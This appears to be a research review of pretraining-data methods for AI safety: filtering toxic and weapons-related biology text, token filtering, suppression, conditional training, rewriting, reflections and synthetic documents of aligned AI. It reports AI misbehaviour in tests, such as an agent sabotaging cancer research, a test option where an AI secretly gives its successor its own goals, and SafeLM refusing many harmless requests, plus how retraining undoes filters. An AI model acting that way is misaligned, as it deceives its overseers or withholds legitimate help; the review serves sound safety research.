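computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Four passes through 240 trillion tokens would make 960 trillion training tokens. With that much data, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters, roughly 350 times as many as Reflection's Beam. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited, as it is for every developer today.

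These experiments measured prediction loss and benchmark accuracy, not harmful behaviour. Low loss is not evidence that a model behaves well, because a model that predicts abusive threads accurately can also write them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models tolerate bad text by processing it separately from good text. If so, a model may still have learned to produce the bad text, and could do so when given the right prompt.

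Some researchers expect filtering to help if a corpus contains many wrong answers to the same question, such as documents that name Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small search of Common Crawl, they found that text supporting correct answers was much more common than text contradicting them. This is reassuring about facts, but there is no comparable majority answer to how a model should respond to an insult. The web contains both angry and patient replies, and a toxicity filter changes their proportions.

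### Filter, correct or both

Across the experiments, base models produce less toxic text when trained on less of it. This is a good reason to filter if a developer plans to publish a base model, since users can run it without post-training or output filters. The reason is weaker if the public can use the model only through the developer's own service, where both also apply.

Developers who keep toxic text can reasonably claim that their models will be better at recognising abuse, which an assistant needs to do to moderate a forum or respond well to a bullied child. The claim that these models will also be politer after correction rests mostly on Li and colleagues' experiments, which used 1-billion-parameter models, toxic text from one extreme forum and a few correction methods. Even if that claim is right, it supports keeping a modest amount of toxic text rather than abandoning filters.

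Steering itself can work on a much larger model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be abusive, then used steering to counteract the instruction. On 42 test prompts, its non-toxicity score rose from 19.6 to between 79.0 and 85.0 out of 100, depending on the method. However, that experiment did not vary the training corpus, and no published study seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' comparison on a larger model. A convincing comparison would give models trained with and without toxic text the same full post-training and have people judge the results.

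## Effects of removing dangerous technical knowledge

A model can pick up rudeness from almost any part of the web, but only a few documents report the result of a particular virology experiment. If a filter removes those documents, the model will probably never learn the result unless someone teaches it later. Post-training can teach a model that has already learned the result to refuse questions on the subject, but the result usually stays in the model, and a little further training can make it accessible again.

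Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this difference in small models that learn chess from records of games. Some models never trained on replies to check. Others learned the skill before the researchers removed it, for example by unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a skill or knowledge. When they later taught both groups to reply to check, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5–20 times as much data as those that had lost it, even when both started at the same level.

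The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering training data could keep a language model ignorant of weapons-related biology. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. They targeted published biology that is close to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself, as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

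Their filter begins with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a large language model extracted from about 15,000 research papers on the target subjects. This first step flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. In a test, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus.

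The strong filter used the list alone and removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even when the classifier checked flagged documents at both stages, building and running the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

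Most of what the strong filter removed was probably harmless. In another version of the filter, EleutherAI set the classifier's threshold at 0.5, and the list and classifier together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier was roughly right at that threshold, about nine in ten of the documents the list flagged had little to do with the targeted knowledge.

The table shows the models' scores. Guessing would score 25% on each of the biology tests.

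| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that are easy to guess from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Questions asked without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
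| HellaSwag (common sense) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on the general tests. The weakly filtered model scored seven points higher on LAMBADA, but filtering probably didn't cause the gain, because a little extra training on exam questions moved LAMBADA scores by 8–10 points.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

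The biology questions come from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Anthropic also used. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is higher than both filtered models and requires no knowledge of biology. The scores in the first row are therefore a poor measure of what any of the models know.

To find the questions that could be answered from the options alone, the researchers showed three other language models only the answer options. The models still scored 50–55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. On the remaining 868 questions, filtering the training data removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

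Some of the 405 questions may still measure knowledge. The strong filter lowered scores on them by 24 points, and there is no obvious reason why training on less biology would make a model worse at identifying the longest answer. A model could also answer these questions correctly by recognising which of the four options is true.

The strictest test presented each answer option to the model separately. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The model with the strong filter scored 24.4%, no better than guessing. Depending on the test, filtering removed half or all of the advantage over guessing, compared with the third that Chen and colleagues reported at Anthropic.

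The filtered models might also have done badly because they had seen fewer exam questions. EleutherAI checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap stayed the same.

### Resistance to retraining

EleutherAI compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. At first the two worked about equally well. The researchers then retrained the models on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with weapons-related biology. The models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge of that subject, while the filtered models did not improve. Since the articles did not teach the subject to the filtered models, the models with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge.

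Retraining on the target subject itself is a harder test, and the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the post-training methods withstood.

But Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055% of the models' original training text. EleutherAI acknowledges that someone who can retrain a model for a hundred steps can continue for thousands at little extra cost. It expects suitable text to be the main obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. Nobody has established how good the text would have to be. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering was moderately effective but did not withstand modest retraining on the removed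 data.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. EleutherAI suggests that a company running a model on its own servers could make use of this by letting trusted researchers connect the model to a restricted database of such information, while everyone else uses the model without it.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence is unwanted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, tests a filter that acts on individual tokens. GPT-2 provides one reason to expect this to work better. OpenAI trained the model on English documents, but it still learned some French from short phrases quoted in a few of them. A document filter could have prevented this only by deleting a lot of useful English.

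Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their classifier scores each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. To label its training examples, they used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into recognisable features, and marked tokens that strongly activated medical features. They then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens so the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter", not only "catheter".

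The experiments tested two ways of using the classifier. Masking leaves medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Removal does not train the model to predict them either, and it replaces each one with a blank. For example, given the invented sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", a model trained with masking reads the whole sentence but learns to predict only "The nurse will" and "before lunch". With removal, the model sees three blanks in place of "insert the catheter". Removal makes the text less coherent, but masking lets the model learn something about the medical words from their use as context.

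One experiment compared token and document filters in models with 521 million parameters, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both filters reduced the models' ability to predict medical text by the same amount, token filtering did less damage to their ability to predict biology text.

They measured the effect on larger models as a slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀

The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The best model size for a given amount of computation grows roughly with the square root of that computation. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 20 million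 parameters, and the model trained with document filtering did about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the large difference between the methods. The smallest models compared had 61 million parameters, so the calculation seems to extrapolate the trend for unfiltered models to sizes well below those Rathi and Radford trained.

Other tests support the result. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. They also answered common health questions badly, and one model said that bone cysts were "a type of bacteria". Claude Sonnet 4 rated their answers much less correct than the unfiltered model's. The paper gives the difference as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

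Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from training data made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions, whereas models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. After refusal training, the token-filtered models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. They probably only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one and discuss the other. Models trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

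### When the filter misses something

Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold can compensate for a weak classifier, but the model then needs more training to make up for the lost text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce the effect of documents that a classifier misses. They reserved a small part of a model for biology, let text labelled as biology change only that part, and deleted the part after training. Biology text that the classifier had missed could change the whole model, but it mostly changed the reserved part, so the deletion removed much of that knowledge too. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for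 the same performance on other subjects. Training took about 6% more computation.

Their model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, compared with 85–92 million after ordinary filtering and 13 million after unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, but 13 times as many after token removal. These experiments differ in subject, model size and unlearning data, so none of the ratios is a reliable guide to how long a filter would remain effective in a commercial model.

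### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can also use the removed documents to train against the unwanted knowledge. EleutherAI had already added false biology documents to its filtered corpus, with little success. In DETER (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi instead trained the model to be bad at predicting real medical text.

After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they took one step in the opposite direction on the 5% of the original text that their classifier had rated most medical. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

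ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the step size, and ∇L for the direction in which prediction error rises fastest. The ordinary step makes the kept text easier to predict, while the suppression step makes medical text harder to predict. The strength, c, was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

To measure how long the effect lasted, the researchers retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. They applied unlearning and DETER each in addition to document filtering.

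| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the retraining needed after document filtering about 20-fold. Its prediction of general text barely changed. The model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with document filtering alone, but better than with token filtering.

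Glarou and Jaggi stress that all these amounts are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. Retraining eventually undid the effects of every method. DETER's lead was also narrower on medical questions, where token filtering caught up by the end of retraining in both larger models.

These numbers may be so much lower than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because the unfiltered models were easy to match. They had trained on at most about 20 billion tokens and probably knew little medicine. A model can also get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts that an exam would test.

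### How long a filter delays learning

Larger models are more likely to work out what a filter has removed because they learn more from the remaining text. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which nobody gave check. When these models first encountered a check, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on checks. The models trained without checks were clearly worse at identifying legal replies, but they had learned from ordinary play how to choose a good one.

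Something similar can happen with facts. Marosi and Antal trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text without training them to name a country's capital. They then taught one copy of a finished model the real capitals and another copy a shuffled list that assigned each country the wrong one. The shuffled list took 12 times as much data to learn as the real one, compared with only 1.3 times as much for an untrained model. The finished model must therefore have already learned a good deal about which city belonged to which country.

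They also removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from the training corpus of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When then trained on the unfiltered corpus, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the data the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After a longer period of this training, equal to 13% of its original training, 37% of its test programs compiled, up from 18% and close to the unfiltered model's 41%.

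These results help explain why filtering can look both stronger and weaker in larger models. The gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model grows with size, as Rathi and Radford found, because a larger unfiltered model makes better use of the removed text. But a larger filtered model has also learned more relevant information, so it needs less of the removed text to catch up. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the largest model had about nine times as much pretraining text as the smallest, yet it needed slightly less retraining than the smallest after document filtering.

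O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, has written that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

### Knowledge and disposition

Filtering may do much less to change how a model tends to behave. EleutherAI tested two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from another team, which had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training corpus for only one. That assistant was only slightly more resistant to retraining than the other and was more vulnerable to some prompts designed to make it comply with harmful requests, while circuit breaking helped both assistants.

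The researchers suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents. They doubt it works on toxicity, willingness to help with harmful requests, or adherence to a set of principles, none of which requires precise information. A model can make up an insult from ordinary words, but it is unlikely to guess the details of an experiment. This distinction would also reconcile their results with Li and colleagues' finding that some toxic text made a model easier to correct.

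The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from models that differ in size, training and type of filter. A better test would remove a body of facts from one copy of a model and examples of a disposition from another, then retrain both the same way. Skills such as chess and programming fit neither category neatly, since a model can learn part of them from text that no filter for the subject would remove.

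Rathi and Radford are more optimistic, and expect their results to extend to text that encourages bad conduct by AI systems. They also suggest removing information about how developers test and monitor models. This information would help a model deceive its developers, and filters seem to handle this kind of knowledge best. Tice and colleagues' results give this view some support, but their blocklist removed both kinds of text at once, so the separate effects are unknown.

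## Labelling and rewriting unwanted text instead of deleting it

A filter that deletes a rude forum post also deletes any good advice in it. Labelling and rewriting are two ways to keep the useful part. The table shows how each might treat an invented post about glass dishes.

| Version | Text | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Only an idiot puts a frozen glass dish in a hot oven. The outside heats faster than the inside, so it cracks. | Why the dish cracks, and that people who give this advice insult the reader |
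| Labelled | *Bad:* Only an idiot puts a frozen glass dish in a hot oven. *Good:* The outside heats faster than the inside, so it cracks. | Why the dish cracks, how to insult the reader, and that the insult goes with the "bad" label |
| Rewritten | A frozen glass dish can crack in a hot oven because the outside heats faster than the inside. It's an easy mistake, and calling people idiots for it only discourages them from asking. | Why the dish cracks, and a reason to explain it politely |

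A model trained on the labelled version can still write the insult. Rewriting keeps the insult's original wording out of the training data, but any factual errors the rewriter makes end up there instead.

### Conditional training

Conditional training, the labelling method, has four steps:

1. A classifier or a simple rule scores every sentence in the corpus.
2. The developer puts a "good" label before each sentence that scores above a threshold and a "bad" label before the rest.
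3. The model trains on all of it, labels included, by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" label.

Ordinary training teaches a model the overall mixture of good and bad text. Ignoring context, the mixture is:

p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

Conditional training teaches a model wanted and unwanted text under separate labels, and the "good" label then selects the wanted text. The output can only be as clean as the labels. If 2% of sentences are toxic and the classifier recognises 90% of them, about 0.2% of the sentences labelled "good" will still be toxic. A model that imitates those sentences perfectly will produce toxic text about 0.2% of the time.

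In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared conditional training with four other ways of using the scores. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, avoid revealing personal information, and write code that follows Python's style guide.

| Method | What it does with the scores | Result |
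|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels each sentence or line | Among the best trade-offs on all three tasks |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score | Best or second best at reducing unwanted text, but drifted furthest from GPT-3's writing on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains the model to make low-scoring text less probable | Worked well on toxicity but only slightly on the other tasks |
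| Reward-weighted regression | Gives high-scoring text more weight | Small improvement, significant loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives more weight to text that scores better than expected | Much the same |

Korbak and colleagues treated similarity to GPT-3, a far more capable model, as a rough measure of general ability.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of 4,096 samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011. But the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the samples, which may exaggerate the improvement, as with Perspective. The model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at guessing the last word of a passage. It did worse on programming problems. Only filtering matched ordinary training on those, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

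The labels helped most when the researchers used them from the start of training. For personal information, the violation rate was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway through, and 0.0023 when they used them only for about the last tenth. In a blog post also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, they suggest that learning good behaviour from scratch is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but acknowledge that they have no strong evidence for this.

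The main objection to conditional training is that the unwanted knowledge stays in the model. This may be an advantage for toxicity, because it helps the model recognise abuse, but it defeats the purpose for dangerous technical knowledge, because anyone who can run the model without restrictions can leave out the "good" label or ask for the "bad" one. Even with the "good" label, an automated search for hostile prompts found increasingly effective ones over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off, although the labelled models resisted these prompts much better than ordinary models did.

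### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labelling with rewriting to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They had a GPT-4 model rate about 10,000 web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), with a short reason for each rating, and trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. A larger model, Qwen 2.5-7B, also rated each page, and they used the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful pages than either rater would alone, but also wrongly flags more harmless ones.

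What happened next depended on the score:

- **Rewriting:** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, adding context about why the material is sensitive. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.
- **Refusals:** pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and sometimes suggests an alternative.
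- **Moral education:** the same model turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request, so that the lesson did not appear only in conversations.
- **Harmfulness tag:** unsafe text contained the same special marker that Sam and colleagues later used.

The tag is a variant of the "bad" label. SafeLM describes a tag search that discards the half of its candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

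Rewriting doesn't always preserve the facts. In one published example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Its published opening leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims, and describes the victims hanging from trees, a detail the rewriting model added. When the facts themselves are dangerous, even an accurate rewrite is a problem, because a model trained on it still learns them.

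Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests a model complies with, at three stages. All the models had the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals. The last stage was further training on school mathematics problems, because even training unrelated to safety can undo a model's safety.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with the tag search |
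|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from the last row, with a small rounding difference. There was little left to improve straight after post-training. The benefit appeared after further training, which companies often do to adapt a model to their own work.

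The 8.4% attack success rate also depends on the search procedure, which someone who downloads the model can switch off. Without it, the rate was 23.0%. The ordinary model had no comparable protection while generating text, so a fairer test would have given it an output filter.

### What each part contributes

Maini and colleagues also added the parts one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training.

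| Training text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% |
| With the tag search | 8.3% |

Deleting all unsafe text made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits Li and colleagues' evidence that training on some toxic text makes a model easier to correct.

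The tag search reduced attack success the most, by 14.7 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The tag had to be present during pretraining, since attack success was about 30% when the researchers introduced it only in post-training. The paper's text describes moral education as the largest gain and gives the final attack success rate as 20.0%, but its chart shows 23.0%. On either figure, moral education reduced attack success by less than refusals did. However, it was added after the other text, when there was less room to reduce attack success, so its measured effect might have been larger in a different order.

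The two assistants that EleutherAI re-tested for *Deep Ignorance* came from this project. Filtering helped little in those assistants, which supports the finding that deletion alone isn't enough, but the re-test didn't cover the full combination of rewriting, refusals and tags.

EleutherAI also tried its own method on both models, training them on harmful answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to still comply with the request but give useless information. Unlike circuit breaking, this was largely ineffective.

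SafeLM's developers may also have identified harmful text inaccurately. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports an audit in which most of their classifier's most severe labels proved wrong. The second rater in that audit also gave a lower score to 98% of the pages the classifier had scored 4. The audit used a different corpus, but if the classifier's precision was similar on the original one, most of the refusals and moral lessons came from pages that were not seriously harmful. Those examples might still teach a model to refuse, because the rewriting model was instructed to produce a harmful request whatever the page contained.

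A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals. The later audit used a different set of harmless requests, and SafeLM refused 33.2% of them, compared with 13.6–17.2% for the auditors' own models of the same size. When the auditors repeated SafeLM's post-training with their own data, its refusals fell to 17.3%, but it also became easier to attack. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from its post-training.

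### When to start

Sam and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Maini's, tested when to introduce these methods during pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe pages until they added the rewritten text, refusals and tags. They added these at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The table shows which starting point made the models safest.

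| Test | Ordinary generation | Generation with the tag search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20–60% | From the start |
| After post-training | 20–60% | From the start |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | From the start |
| Automated attack | No clear difference | 20–60% |

The base model that trained only on safe pages was the least safe under ordinary generation, in line with the earlier results on deletion.

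The tag search probably works better when tagging starts early because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity also distinguished safe from harmful text most easily when the tags were present from the beginning. Korbak and colleagues likewise found that labels work best when used throughout training.

It's less clear why a delay helps under ordinary generation. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety, but they did not test this. Starting earlier also meant training on more rewritten text and refusals, so the experiment changed both amount and timing. Amount alone can't explain the pattern, because the models trained on the most of this text were not always the safest.

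Starting early did not obviously reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven general tests was 37.2% with a start at 0%, and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe pages. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. Rewriting may therefore restore some of the facts that deletion removes, although Sam and colleagues attribute the gains more generally to the quality of the synthetic text.

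### Adding reflections to the original text

A third option is to leave a document unchanged and add a comment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), a language model wrote short first-person reflections on about 10% of the documents in a corpus. For the post about glass dishes, a reflection might read, "The advice is right, but I'd give it without insulting anyone."

The method builds on Anthropic's theory that post-training selects the assistant from the characters a model learned in pretraining. The researchers wanted one of those characters to have values they chose. Tice and colleagues pursue a similar aim with newly written documents about AI conduct.

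The values came from a constitution, a written set of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, harm and privacy. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and cited any principles that applied. They covered every document that SafeLM's classifier scored 3 or higher, and an equal amount of harmless text so that the character wouldn't appear only beside harmful material. They made up about 0.55% of the training tokens.

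Each reflection appeared at a random point in the document, after a marker for the assistant. The model learned to predict both the document and the reflection. Its context excluded the reflection when it predicted the rest of the document, so the reflection did not affect what it learned about the original text.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with reflections throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, at both stages, or not at all. Another model trained without the harmful documents. All of them then had the same post-training on answers written in the reflections' voice. There were three tests:

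- **Following the constitution:** the model chose among four actions, only one of which complied with the principles. The model with reflections throughout pretraining scored 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model.
- **Moral dilemmas:** the model chose between two actions, for example whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hide them so that patients could keep taking it. Reflections throughout pretraining reduced the rate of risky choices by 18.2 percentage points.
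- **Resisting attacks:** every model with reflections complied with fewer harmful requests than the ordinary and filtered models. Reflections in midtraining alone were enough for this.

Midtraining alone had little effect on the first test and didn't reduce risky choices on the second. A late start can therefore strengthen refusals without changing how a model weighs values against each other.

The dilemmas are better evidence of a general change than the constitution test, because the same constitution guided the reflections, the post-training answers and the test's own questions. But both tests measured the probabilities the model gave to fixed options. Models this small often hedge or refuse when asked to answer freely, so the results may not predict what a more capable model would do when it can act. A notable exception to the results was that the ordinary model made the fewest risky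 choices on dilemmas about accepting human correction.

Smaller versions of the experiment, with 1.7-billion-parameter models, helped to show which features mattered. Scores on the constitution test were low even with the standard reflections, at 37%, compared with 26% without any and 25% for guessing. Writing the reflections in the third person, or replacing them with plain summaries, left the model's score close to an ordinary model's. Keeping the reflections but not training the model to predict the harmful documents had the same effect, so the model apparently needed to learn the unwanted text as well as the response to it.

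At that size, reflections reduced risky choices by only 2.2 points. The researchers conclude that small experiments may underestimate the method, but they tested only two sizes, and the larger model also had five times as much training text.

The effect also depended on post-training, and the advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers to the same prompts. For the model with reflections at both stages, attack success was 39% after ordinary post-training and 12% after matching post-training. Some of what the model learned in pretraining carried over without post-training examples to reinforce it. After the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle, the model with reflections throughout pretraining still cited it about a fifth as often as before, while the ordinary model never did.

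Finally, the researchers trained the finished assistants further on chemistry lessons. The models with early reflections kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, but compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across all the models, and early reflections gave no clear protection. This is less encouraging than Maini and colleagues' result after mathematics training, although the training data and tests differed. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought compliance back to about 2%. A developer can add such examples whenever it retrains its own model, but cannot make people who download the model do the same.

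## Synthetic documents that show good behaviour

The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comment on documents already in the corpus. A developer can also add new documents in which AI systems behave well. The hypothesis is that a model acting as an AI assistant draws on the portrayals of AI in its training text, many of which come from science fiction, news about failures, and research on how AI could go wrong. An AI system is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve, for example by deceiving them. Tice and colleagues call it "self-fulfilling misalignment" when a model learns misaligned behaviour from text about misaligned AI.

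Anthropic found some support for this idea in a test that gives an AI agent the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the agent had a name other than Claude. Post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, and Anthropic thinks the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining when it was given another name.

### From a specification to a corpus

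The documents usually come from a language model, in roughly these steps:

1. The developer writes a short specification of what the model should learn, such as "AI assistants report their own mistakes, even ones nobody would notice."
2. A language model breaks this into key facts: the assistant reports a mistake promptly, explains what it affects, and does so because people can't fix a problem they don't know about.
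3. The model lists types of document in which those facts could plausibly appear, such as a news report, a lecture or a short story.
4. It writes many documents for each combination of fact and type.
5. A program or a second model checks the results, then discards or rewrites documents that contradict the specification or repeat each other.
6. The developer mixes the documents with ordinary text so that the model keeps its general abilities.

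Teams differ in how much synthetic text they use and how they generate it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, mixed synthetic and ordinary text in equal parts, while Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used a template with blanks for the institution, subject, document type and style of reasoning. Their lists of 50 institutions, 40 subjects, 8 document types and 7 styles allow 112,000 combinations, from which they drew a few thousand at random.

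The choice of model that writes the documents can affect the results. With the same template, a model trained on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7% on Brazilek and Tidmarsh's test of concern for animals, compared with 38.4% for documents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for those from Grok 4 Fast. They trained only one model on each set, so some of the difference may be chance.

Rewriting synthetic data can greatly change how a model behaves. Anthropic generated conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma, then had Claude revise each answer to fit its constitution, the document that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Models trained on the revised answers misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios, compared with 19% for models trained on the unrevised answers. The training data consisted of conversations, so the result is only indirect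 evidence about synthetic documents.

Generating the text is cheap compared with training. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens and estimate that training each of their models cost about $35,000.

### Four models trained from scratch

In January 2026, Tice and colleagues published the most direct test of the hypothesis. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a blocklist removed most writing about AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

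The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the current AI's goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

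| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones did. But the article questions favour adding examples, because Tice and colleagues wrote the documents to match them. For each question, the corpus contained an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the aligned option and explained why it had avoided the other.

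The aligned documents helped just as much on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. This rules out simple memorisation of the scenarios. It is weaker evidence that the model would behave well in general, because a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and an AI safety textbook covers many of the same dangers as AI safety articles.

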